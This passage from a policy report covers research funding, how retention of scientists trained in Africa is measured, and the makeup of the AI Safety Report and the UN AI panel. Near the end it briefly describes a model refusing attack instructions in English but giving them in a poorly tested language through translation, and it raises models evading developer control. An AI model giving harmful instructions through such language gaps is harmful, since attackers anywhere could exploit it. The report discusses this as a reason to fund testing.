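The laboratories that did well in emergencies had received years of support. Botswana's partnership with Harvard had run for 25 years when it found Omicron. This doesn't prove that long funding works, because some laboratories with equally long support may have achieved little and attracted no attention. But five years, the length of a typical grant, is barely enough time for a doctorate and a first paper. *Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI) in Zimbabwe*, an account from one of the schools, lists the short grants as an obstacle to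 continuing the work.

The African Academy of Sciences described the first phase of DELTAS Africa as a five-year scheme within a 20-year strategy. But the second phase runs only from 2023 to 2026 and has less money per group. The first phase gave 11 groups $100 million, or about $9 million each. The second gives 14 groups $70 million, or $5 million each (Science for Africa Foundation, *Launching a $70M Programme to Drive Quality Health Research*, 2023).

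MEPI paid African institutions directly, and their lead researchers decided how to run the work within the terms of the grant. In the first year they set up a council to steer the whole programme, and it later grew into a lasting African forum for health education and research. AIACC's organisers also gave its teams more control than first planned, and Hay and colleagues found that team leaders kept working after the project ended partly because the organisers had trusted them. Neither programme tried a different arrangement for comparison, but both accounts fit the expectation that someone who has managed a budget and hired staff is better prepared to win the next grant than someone who has only collected samples.

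Few programmes planned for the jobs that trainees would need afterwards. MEPI paid for 51 new staff at six schools, which expected to keep 47 of them. That is few for a $130 million programme, but a permanent post lets a researcher train others for decades. *The Collaborative African Genomics Network (CAfGEN)*, on an H3Africa project in Botswana and Uganda, reports that its trainees returned to university posts in their home countries.

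Nearly all the programmes relied on countries that already had strong institutions. DELTAS Africa's second phase includes institutions in 36 countries, but according to the Science for Africa Foundation, institutions in just nine countries lead all 14 groups. Three of the Degrees Initiative's 14 AR7 researchers work at the University of Cape Town. None of MEPI's 12 countries is French-speaking. So the grantees included no school in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the study of the Lake Kivu floods failed for lack of rainfall records.

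Funders have a good reason to choose strong institutions, because an advanced laboratory needs reliable power, suppliers and colleagues. If de Oliveira's funders had divided his network's money equally among 50 countries, probably none of those countries could have identified Omicron so quickly. But a funder who always picks the strongest applicant will keep picking the same few universities. As a compromise, a funder could support a strong centre on condition that it pays for staff and equipment at a partner in a country with neither, and let the partner control that part of the budget.

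## Whether trained scientists stay

Training programmes help a country do its own research only if enough of the people they train go on working there. Most programmes report that the great majority do. But "retention" can mean staying in the home country, in the wider region, in research, or at the institution the programme supported, and the choice of measure can greatly change the result.

Suppose a funder pays for 100 Malawian scientists to take doctorates. Five years after they finish, 40 do research at the university the funder supports, and 12 do research elsewhere in Malawi. Another 18 work in Malawi for ministries, hospitals and aid agencies. Another 15 have moved to other African countries, where ten of them do research, and the last 15 do research in Europe or North America.

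| What "retained" means | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| Works in Africa | 85% |
| Works in research, anywhere | 77% |
| Works in Malawi | 70% |
| Works in research in Malawi | 52% |
| Works in research at the supported university | 40% |

The funder could truthfully report 85%, while the head of the university sees 40%. For a global assessment that needs authors who know Malawian data, 52% is probably the most useful figure, but programmes seldom publish it.

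### The people nobody could trace

TDR, a tropical disease research programme based at WHO, has tried harder than most to track its trainees' careers. In *Tracking the career development of scientists in low- and middle-income countries*, Halpaap, Vahedi and colleagues (2017) identified 304 people who had finished a degree with TDR's help between 2000 and 2012. Of these, 117 agreed to take part and 77 answered the questionnaire. Of the 77, 96% had returned to their home region after their studies and 89% worked as academic researchers.

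The 96% return rate is less impressive than it looks, because it counts anyone living in their home WHO region as having returned. There are only six regions, so a Malawian who settled in Johannesburg would count. The rate also includes the two thirds or so of respondents who studied in their own region and so hadn't left it for their training. If the three people who stayed in a high-income country were all among the 27 or so who studied outside their region, the return rate for people who actually left was about 89%.

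A bigger problem is the 227 people who didn't answer. The true return rate could be anywhere from 24%, if all of them stayed abroad, to 99%, if none did. Neither extreme is likely, but emigrants are probably overrepresented among those who didn't answer, because TDR was writing to old e-mail addresses and people who move abroad often lose theirs.

TDR avoided this problem in Brazil, where researchers need a profile in a national database to apply for grants or university posts. Staff looked up 212 former trainees and found that 86% had updated their profiles in the previous two years and were still in research. This is better evidence than the survey because it doesn't depend on anyone replying. However, a profile doesn't prove that its owner lives in Brazil, and Brazil has far more research jobs than most of the countries where TDR works.

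The Fogarty International Center, the NIH's international arm, has a well-known return rate of 80% for its trainees. The figure comes from *Strategies to discourage brain drain*, by Kupfer, Hofman and colleagues, who used data on 186 trainees in five long-running American HIV programmes. They admit that they had no good comparison group. The closest they found were return rates of 46% for foreign science and engineering doctoral students in the United States and 44% for Africans taking health doctorates in North America.

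Those two figures cover only doctorates, whereas the 80% includes master's students, who returned home most often. Njoroge, reporting on the same survey for the news site SciDev.Net, gives return rates of 89% for master's students, 78% for doctoral students and 68% for postdoctoral researchers. The fair comparison is therefore 78% against 46% or 44%. The gap is still large, but some of the programmes favoured applicants who already belonged to a partner institution at home. Return rates also varied more by country than by level of study, from 100% for Peru and Thailand to 31% for India, so a programme's rate can depend heavily on which countries it recruits from.

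Fogarty's latest evaluation doesn't give a return rate. Wolfman, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Two Decades of Fogarty Training*, surveyed 1,477 former fellows, about half of whom seem to have been Americans, judging by the replies. They report a 56% response rate for the careers survey, but the 690 replies are 47% of 1,477, or 52% without the 150 or so people whose addresses they couldn't find. Among 427 respondents from the earlier cohorts, 59% worked mainly in research. Wolfman and colleagues acknowledge that fellows who had kept in touch with the programme may have been more likely to answer. *The Impact of the Fogarty International Clinical Scholars and Fellows Program* had already recommended publishing long-term retention by year of training.

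MEPI, the American programme for African medical schools, aimed to increase the "retention of physicians and scientists where they are most needed", according to *The Medical Education Partnership Initiative (MEPI), a collaborative paradigm*. But the retention table in Omaswa and colleagues contains only headcounts. Staff at the Ugandan schools, for example, rose from 490 in 2010 to 788 in 2015, which could mean that nobody left and 298 people joined, or that 200 left and 498 joined. *Medical Education Partnership Initiative gives birth to AFREhealth* lists better staff retention among the programme's achievements. That may be right, but headcounts can't show whether staff stayed.

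Comparable figures for climate fellowships are hard to find. Consultants evaluated AIACC too soon after the project ended to see who left, and CLARE's list of IPCC contributors doesn't cover its other researchers.

Even a complete count of graduates can mislead if it is made too soon after they finish training. *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa* traced graduates of courses for outbreak investigators in Uganda and Zimbabwe and found 85% of them working in their home countries. But of the 26 graduates in Zimbabwe's first five cohorts, only 11 still worked there, while 11 were abroad and four had died. All 39 graduates of Zimbabwe's last four cohorts were still in the country, probably in part because they had had less time to leave. Heavy losses aren't inevitable, since Uganda kept 42 of the 49 graduates in its first five cohorts. Still, a growing programme's retention rate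 will tend to look too high because so many of its graduates are recent.

### Degrees abroad, at home and in between

In its first decade, TDR found that a doctorate in Britain or the United States cost about $100,000 and that young scientists struggled to re-establish themselves after years away. In the mid-1980s it moved to "sandwich" doctorates. In these, according to *Strengthening Research Capacity* (Ogundahunsi, Vahedi and colleagues, 2015), a student takes courses abroad, does the research at home, then returns abroad to write and defend the thesis. The paper says that over 85% of past grantees went home and stayed active in their field, but gives no response rate.

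A student on a sandwich degree does her research at home, so she finishes with local data, local colleagues and a subject that somebody there may pay her to continue. This is a better argument for sandwich degrees than the claim that less time abroad means fewer emigrants, because the Fogarty survey found no link between the length of training and whether people went home.

Training people entirely within Africa has had mixed results. *Lessons learned from regional training of paediatric nephrology fellows in Africa* reports that all 27 of the children's kidney specialists it followed went home for at least two years, and only two later emigrated. These were hospital doctors, however, and hospitals usually have work for specialists. Researchers may have more trouble finding work. In *Strengthening health research capacity for postgraduate trainees*, a study of an African research training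 programme, two trainees say they took up opportunities in Europe because there were few in their fields in Africa. One of them, a doctoral student, concluded that "the capacity benefits Europe".

Halpaap and colleagues compared 15 Africans who had studied in high-income countries with 20 who had studied in Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, and found no difference in their answers. Only three people in the whole survey stayed in a high-income country, so they could hardly have found one. Cost is a stronger reason than retention to train people in the region.

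Re-entry grants pay for a scientist's first project after she comes home. Some of Fogarty's HIV trainees could apply for $25,000. *Impact of Health Research Capacity Strengthening in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Minja, Nsanzabana and colleagues, 2011) reports responses from 25 of 40 people who had received re-entry grants from TDR. The share of their research groups winning competitive grants had risen from 67% to 85%. This suggests that the grants help scientists continue their research, but it can't show that the grants brought them home, because the recipients were returning anyway. *Strategies for Aspiring Biomedical Researchers in Resource-Limited Environments* describes a Peruvian university that pays returning PhDs a relatively high salary for one or two years while they look for funding.

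Some American programme directors have instead asked trainees to sign return agreements, refused to support visa extensions, or required anyone who stayed to repay the cost of the training. Each director used several methods at once, so nobody can say which worked. Repayment is a weak deterrent for someone with a good job offer. A study of high academic achievers from five countries found that they earned on average $35,000 to $79,000 a year more after migrating. That extra income would cover a $100,000 debt in 15 months to three years, before tax and living costs.

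A job to come back to probably matters more. TDR required candidates to have worked for an institution in a poorer country for at least a year, and to have a contract promising them the same or an equivalent post after training. An exchange between a Ugandan hospital and an American university chose junior staff rather than students. Most interviewees in *The Effect of a Bidirectional Exchange on Faculty and Institutional Development* noted that every participant had stayed in the Ugandan health system, and half attributed this to the focus on staff. But requiring an employer excludes talented graduates who don't have one. *Effectiveness of strategies for discouraging brain drain*, a reply to Kupfer and colleagues, argues that return schemes need long-term support from governments and research institutions at home.

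### When emigration helps the country left behind

The traditional objection to emigration is that poor countries pay to educate people who then work and pay taxes elsewhere. IZA World of Labor's *The brain drain from developing countries* traces this view to the earliest studies. The objection is weaker when a foreign donor paid for the doctorate, though the home country usually paid for the earlier schooling.

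Many economists now think that emigration can leave a country with more skilled people than it would otherwise have had. *Brain drain or brain gain* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence in *Science*. Its best example is nursing in the Philippines. When the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006, about 27,000 Filipino nurses left for America, but about 114,000 new nurses qualified. Many had presumably trained in the hope of leaving and then stayed. One study that tried to isolate the effect of the visas estimated that nine new nurses qualified for each one who left. Emigrants also send money home, some of which pays for schooling, and pass on ideas and contacts.

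It is doubtful whether this works for researchers. Philippine colleges could add nursing places quickly, but a university can't expand its doctoral programme without supervisors, who are among the people most able to leave. Batista and colleagues add that most of the evidence comes from large middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and the Philippines, and that much of it doesn't distinguish between types of skilled migrants.

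Their review covers scientists only briefly, and its clearest findings about them concern those who returned home. When an African scientist trained in the United States returns, colleagues who never left publish 12% more. Fulbright fellows, whose American scholarships require them to go home, are cited 90% more in their own countries than a comparison group. But cross-border collaboration fell when researchers left the EU's newer member states for older ones. These findings are a good case for letting scientists go abroad and making it attractive to return. They are much less reassuring for a country whose scientists never come back, and the review reports that 91% of Ethiopian-born PhD holders live abroad.

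Scientists who emigrate can still contribute to global assessments, as IPCC authors from the global South who work in the North have done. But a scientist who has left Addis Ababa is no longer there to supervise the next students.

### Leaving research without leaving the country

Trained scientists can leave research without leaving the country. International organisations and aid agencies need local staff who write good English, understand statistics and can manage a budget, and research training programmes produce people with these skills. If an agency offers a lecturer three times her university salary, she may give up research, but a survey that measures only emigration would still count her as retained.

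The people hired this way often do valuable work, and a former researcher who runs a vaccination campaign may save more lives than her papers would have. But she no longer publishes, so she is unlikely to become an author of an assessment. It is unclear how common this is, but about one respondent in nine to the TDR survey no longer worked as a researcher. All of them said a reason was the difficulty of finding a suitable academic post, and three quarters also cited low pay.

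Research on doctors also suggests that moves within a country deserve more attention. Batista and colleagues cite a study in which the Nigerian government randomly assigned new doctors to rural communities. Infant deaths there fell enough to close the gap with the cities. Those communities had lacked doctors mainly because doctors preferred to work elsewhere in Nigeria.

### When the funder leaves

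Scientists who want to stay need funding for their jobs, and a return agreement does not help if that funding ends. In the TDR survey, 83% of respondents had permanent full-time posts, but grants from outside their institutions paid for 72% of those posts.

This happened in South Africa in 2025. The country had received more direct NIH funding than any other outside the United States, and its Medical Research Council relied on American agencies for 28% of its budget. Spotlight's *SAMRC Rolls Out Rescue Grants* sets out the order of events. The January freeze on foreign aid hit some research projects. In February the Trump administration announced that it would cut support specifically for South Africa. In May the NIH stopped American universities from passing on part of any new or renewed grant to a foreign partner (a subaward). In June it made a temporary exception for human trials already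 under way.

The subaward rule affected every country with American partners. Foreign groups would have to apply for their own linked grants, which could give them more control over their budgets. But a university without a grants office may never manage to apply, so the change favours places that were already strong.

The lost NIH and aid money totaled almost $450 million, according to the Medical Research Council's president, Ntobeko Ntusi. *NIH reverses Trump-era ban on South African research funding* (Sunday Times, 2026) reports that research units dropped projects and laid off grant-funded staff. *World's Largest Research Funder Lifts Ban On South Africa* (Human, 2026) also describes halted clinical trials and many lost research jobs. The council raised about 600 million rand in rescue funds, two thirds of it from the South African treasury and most of the rest from the Gates Foundation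 and Wellcome. At roughly 18 rand to the dollar, that is $33 million, or about 7% of the loss.

In August 2026 the NIH lifted its ban on funding research in South Africa, after its director, Jay Bhattacharya, decided that research grants were not foreign aid and so fell outside the president's order. But *NIH Lifts Ban On Research In South Africa* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that projects must have a scientific reason for taking place abroad, have the potential to benefit Americans' health and pass a State Department review. *NIH funding reprieve should spur SA to invest more in science* (Business Day, 2026) adds that the NIH is approving new grants more slowly, and argues that only more domestic spending can protect South African scientists. Restoring funding after 18 months can't bring back trials that have closed or technicians who have found other work.

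The same memo barred South Africans from Fogarty's training and career grants because South Africa is an upper-middle-income G20 member. Wolfman and colleagues report that Fogarty had already restricted its training programmes in Brazil, China, Mexico and Russia under a G20 rule but had made an exception for South Africa. Ending that exception will hurt other countries too. Ntusi said that many of the people who trained in South Africa on Fogarty programmes came from elsewhere on the continent. In the TDR survey, 79% of the Africans who had studied within Africa did so in Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. Young scientists from countries such as Malawi who would have trained in South Africa may now have to go much further from home or forgo the training.

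## Who writes the international assessments of AI risk

Scientists who move abroad also make it harder to count contributors to the newest global assessments by country. The two main bodies that assess AI risk for governments are the United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI and the team behind the International AI Safety Report. The United Nations lists eight of the panel's 40 members under African countries, but at least four of the eight work in Europe or North America. The report's team started earlier, covers fewer subjects and has almost no writers who work outside those two regions.

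### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain led 28 countries and the European Union in launching it, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it throughout. He and his team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed that autumn, both under the title *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the second edition came out in February 2026. The writers review research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many tasks, but don't recommend policies.

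As chair, Bengio has a lot of control over the report. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gave the chair the final decision on the first edition's scope, writers and wording. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the team jointly had full discretion under Bengio's leadership. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. Government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups then comment on a full draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept.

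The government nominees sit on an advisory panel. The 2026 edition names 29 countries with nominees on the panel, 17 of them in Africa, Asia or Latin America, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. Many of the nominees are officials. The panel members listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 include a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and a project manager from the United Arab Emirates' AI office. The United States is not among the countries named in 2026, and the edition includes no explanation.

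The writers are a much narrower group. The table counts them, including the chair, by the country of the institution listed beside their name. For small institutes, this is the country of the main office. For the UN panel, the table gives two counts, one by the main post in each member's official biography and one by the country under which the UN lists the member. It counts Russia as part of Europe, and Türkiye and Israel as part of Asia.

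| Region | Safety Report 2025, by workplace | Safety Report 2026, by workplace | UN panel, by workplace | UN panel, by listed country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 19 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Europe | 9 | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| Asia | 2 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Oceania | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 34 | 40 | 40 |

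Between the two editions of the Safety Report, the number of writers at American institutions fell from 16 to 11, while the number at British ones rose from 5 to 11. In 2026 only one of the 34 writers, Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing group Concordia AI, clearly worked in the Global South. That is 3%, compared with 11% of the IPCC's authors in 1990 and 42% now. The senior advisers are somewhat more varied, with at least four of the 24 working at universities in Brazil, Chile or China, but they comment on a text that others have planned and written.

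### How the UN chose its panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus in August 2025. An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people. His criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, regional and gender balance, and the inclusion of people from developing countries. He also had to consider governments' nominations, but people could apply without a nomination. No more than two members share a nationality.

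Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. In March 2026 they elected two co-chairs, Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines.

The panel looks less balanced when members are counted by where they work. The UN lists 23 members (58%) under countries in the Global South, defined here as Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and Asia without Japan, but only 15 (38%) clearly work there. This gap of 20 percentage points is much larger than the eight-point gap among the seventh IPCC assessment's authors. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, at least seven members work at American institutions, but the UN lists only two of them under the United States. The other five are listed under Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal.

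### The vote in the General Assembly

The General Assembly often makes such appointments without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Replacing a few members would not resolve the objection about overreach. The panel cannot regulate anything, but its reports could well strengthen the case for rules that the United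 States doesn't want.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, and that this might be a conflict of interest. Neznamov's official biography does list a post at Sberbank.

Developing countries mostly spoke in favour. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. China wanted the panel to treat capacity building as a core issue, and Iran said that developing countries must be heard. Britain urged the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

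The vote shows that most participating governments consider the panel legitimate. But the government that rejected it most firmly also has the most power over the leading AI companies, whose evidence the assessment needs.

### The panel's first report

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its first report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven areas: the science of AI, health, jobs, security, human rights, child safety and governance. It leaves out military uses because the General Assembly excluded them. At the launch, the report's web page offered the executive summary in the UN's six official languages but the full text only in English and French.

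Much of the report deals with concentration. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The members add that research on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economists have focused on advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. The same problem left IPCC authors with few papers on central Africa. The report gives an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which researchers found that machine translation had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

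News coverage mostly repeated the panel's warnings. Ressa told reporters that the members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). However, not every member had to endorse every point. Requiring broad consensus protects credibility, but it may also exclude a risk that only some experts take seriously.

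Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, is mostly favourable. It praises the panel's attention to the Global South and openness about gaps in the evidence, and calls for more on shared computing power, independent testing and the supply of chips and minerals. It celebrates the panel's two Chinese members, so it is not a detached review, but its requests are specific enough for the panel to act on.

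### Approval, money and company secrets

The UN panel and the Safety Report team both work without government approval of the text, as the Global Burden of Disease study does.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the writers | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who decides on the text | The chair and writers | The 40 members |
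| How often it appears | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with updates between them | Every year, with briefs on single topics |
| Who supports it | The British government, with staff from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Access to company evidence | Published work and reviewers' comments | Published work and whatever companies share |

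The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that would amend and approve the panel's report, by a two-thirds vote if it couldn't reach consensus, to win political support. The UN instead chose an arrangement in which its officials neither review nor approve the findings. This avoids the deadlocks of IPCC meetings, but it also removes the stage at which Southern governments have had the most influence on climate reports.

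Neither group can require companies to provide evidence. The UN panel's members write that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 Safety Report, and the UN panel has members who work at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Company employees can correct mistakes, but their jobs don't entitle them to share their employers' unpublished results.

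The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) shows the drawback. The team stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on hard programming and reasoning problems. Bengio added a note warning readers that AI had improved since the team finished, but he had no public information about how o3 performed in real use. OpenAI was not among the companies that reviewed that edition, though it did review the next one.

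Evidence from Chinese companies may be even harder to get. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition, but no major Chinese developer is on the 2026 list of reviewers.

### What the two bodies borrowed

In 2024 the UK government said that practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired its guiding principles for the Safety Report. Like those bodies' assessments, the report reviews existing research, uses outside reviewers and makes no policy recommendations. The government also promises, in *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel* (2024), that the writers can note dissenting views.

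The UN panel's membership is more like the IPCC's. It has regional and gender balance, and one co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one, as in the IPCC's working groups. Its limit of two members per nationality is stricter than any IPCC rule. The panel relies on voluntary contributions from a few donors, as the IPCC's trust fund does.

Neither AI body lists contributors in a role like that of the IPCC's chapter scientists. Three people from the United Nations University help the UN panel with editing and drafting, and they answer to the panel on content. Their help saves the members time but doesn't train young researchers in the countries where AI expertise is scarce.

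The two AI assessments are also less separate than WHO's and IHME's estimates of disease. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members have had a role in the Safety Report: Bengio; Hoda Heidari, who wrote for the first edition; Balaraman Ravindran, whom India nominated to the report's advisory panel; and the senior advisers Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Mila reports that several other people from its community contributed to the UN report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for some of its main claims, including the "evidence dilemma" governments face when they must act before the evidence is complete. Relying on the Safety Report saves work, but a mistake in it could easily reappear in the UN report.

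### Has balance cost technical depth?

A limit of two seats per nationality may force a panel to turn away better-qualified people from the United States and China, since few people elsewhere have helped train the most advanced models. However, giving American professors more seats would not supply much of the missing knowledge, because most of them haven't trained such a model either. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025.

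With 2,600 applicants for 40 seats, the UN could probably select for both quality and balance. Even if only a tenth were fully qualified, it had 260 people to choose from. The names of the rejected applicants would be better evidence, but the UN has not published them. No speaker in the UN's summary of the General Assembly debate questioned the members' technical ability.

The reports do differ in depth. The main text of the UN report is fewer than 40 pages long, while the 2026 Safety Report has more than 130 pages on a narrower subject. But the UN members had less than four months, and their mandate covers agriculture, schools and human rights as well as dangerous capabilities. Some of them specialize in other fields, such as Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna, and Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights in London. The panel included them because its mandate is broad, so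 dropping regional balance would not have replaced them with engineers. A fairer comparison will be possible when the panel publishes its fuller report for the UN's dialogue on AI governance in May 2027.

### Who sets the agenda?

The opposite complaint is that a balanced list of names can still leave the important choices with a few countries. There is decent evidence of this for the Safety Report. Britain started the project and supplies much of its staff, the chair decided the first edition's scope, and most UN members have no nominee on its advisory panel.

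The scope has since narrowed to risks from the most advanced systems. The 2026 edition drops the 2025 edition's sections on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration. It also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm as subjects. Bengio explains that the team consulted widely and wanted to complement the UN panel. That is a sensible way to avoid duplication, and the UN report does cover the divide between countries at length. But this division of work leaves the report on the most extreme risks with almost no writers from the Global South, although an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack would affect people there too.

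The complaint is weaker against the UN panel, because all governments could negotiate its mandate and the first report covers much of what developing countries asked for. China, for example, wanted attention to capacity building, and the report has a section on countries' capacity to influence AI. However, the donors are three rich governments and a US-based foundation. Fudan's commentators want such support to bring shared skills and ownership as well as the donors' agendas, but they don't show that any donor influenced the text.

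It is also unclear whether the wider membership changed the content. One member comes from Ethiopia, where many people speak Tigrinya, but the translation study was already public and a panel of Americans could have cited it. The members' account of their work gives the number of meetings but not who proposed each topic or what the panel left out. The panel could add these details to the working rules that Britain asked it to publish.

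## Which remedies carry over to AI risk assessment

Researchers called for an "IPCC for AI" well before the United Nations appointed its panel, but they wanted to copy different parts of the IPCC. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would assess subjects such as the dangerous uses of advanced systems and how to share their benefits. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues thought that no single body could do the job. They wrote the paper after a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI governance initiative.

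Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, and governments would help to write it, as they do in the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrower one every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. Government involvement wins acceptance, but it takes time and lets political interests influence the findings where the science is least certain. Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted to limit government involvement in the yearly report.

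There are now two reports, but governments approve neither. The UN chose a panel of independent members that reports yearly. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a process might weaken the coverage of risk without gaining the acceptance that comes from involving governments. They were probably too pessimistic about acceptance, since 117 governments voted for the panel's members. But voting for a list commits a government to much less than approving findings line by line.

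In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) separated two jobs that the IPCC combines: summarising the evidence and establishing what scientists agree on. He thought that the International AI Safety Report did the first job well and that nobody did the second, though he was writing before the UN set up its panel. He proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, take on the second job. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, but some researchers can't get visas, and Bommasani concedes that the conference depends heavily on industry money. A consensus formed there would therefore come from much the same countries and institutions as the research.

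The IPCC's practice of recording disagreement would be easier to copy because it takes almost no effort. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the UN panel presented a consensus although its mandate is to document disagreements too. Recording dissent would let readers see when, for example, a member from Burkina Faso disagreed with the rest.

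### How far AI differs from climate and health

Climate scientists can download most of the temperature records and model results they assess. In AI, developers hold much of the important evidence, including safety test results, usage data and incident records. They also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and the United Nations panel's members note that nobody outside the developers verifies these thresholds.

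Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked that the IPCC combines results from many independently developed models. This strength is harder to copy for AI, because an assessment would need several groups able to test the same systems, and most of those groups would need the developers' permission. The participants also expected developers to play down their systems' risks, much as some governments press the IPCC for cautious estimates.

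Secrecy isn't unique to AI, though. Outsiders have struggled to reproduce the results of IHME's disease models. Governments guard pathogens too. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to laboratories in WHO's network, because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia couldn't afford. WHO's members agreed in 2011 that countries would share flu viruses with pandemic potential, and that companies using them would give something in return, such as money or vaccines.

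The flu agreement shows that a bargain can secure access to guarded material. But Indonesia had something the companies wanted, whereas poorer countries have less to offer an AI developer. They can still offer customers and speakers of languages that the developer's models handle badly, and their regulators can set conditions for selling there.

The speed of AI progress is a bigger difference. The UN panel cites research which found that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated the doubling time at roughly four months.

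| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings in a one-year cycle | 3 | fewer than 2 |
| Doublings in a six-year cycle | 18 | about 10 |
| A one-hour task after one year | 8 hours | about 3 hours |

This is only an illustration. Eighteen doublings would turn a one-hour task into about 130 years of full-time work, and nobody can know whether the trend would hold that long. The figures are also for software tasks, which are easier to measure than most harms. Even so, a six-year cycle would clearly be too slow for a chapter on what the best systems can do.

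Other parts of an assessment change more slowly. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the UN panel's members attribute the benefit partly to an existing care network that could treat them. The release of new models every few months doesn't change where the eye clinics are. An AI assessment could therefore update its chapters on capabilities often and allow more time for local studies of how people use AI.

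The difference in cost between AI and climate research is partly one of degree, because global climate models need supercomputers too. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. A university in Accra can't build a frontier model with its share of that 10%. But testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and the university could run useful tests if a developer gave it access. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so researchers can download and test those models without asking permission.

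AI companies also hire many of the people who could check their work, at salaries that few universities or ministries can match. Aid agencies similarly draw researchers away, but a researcher who joins an AI company often gains access to evidence that they are not free to publish.

### Risks with and without a field site

A hydrologist who works in Kinshasa knows things about its floods that a hydrologist in London doesn't. For some AI risks, working in a particular place gives no such advantage. Whether a model can help somebody design a pathogen, or can evade its developer's control, is mostly the same question everywhere. A researcher from Kenya may answer it better than one from California, but probably not because of where she is from.

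Other AI risks do have field sites. The UN panel's members report that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. They add that safeguards may not fit local habits, since a scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language. A tester in San Francisco may not know how people in Kampala send money to relatives, so wouldn't think to test for such a scam.

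AI's effects on jobs also vary by place. The panel cites one study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and another from Denmark that found almost no effect on employment or wages. If the effects differ this much between two rich countries, evidence from either is a poor guide to the effects in Lagos.

A safety failure in one language can also put people in other countries at risk. If a model refuses to give instructions for attacking a power station in English but gives them in a poorly tested language, an attacker anywhere can use a translation program to get them. A tester who speaks that language may find the weakness first. Rich countries therefore have their own reason to pay for such tests, which is harder to show for many other kinds of local research.

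### Whether concentration makes the work faster

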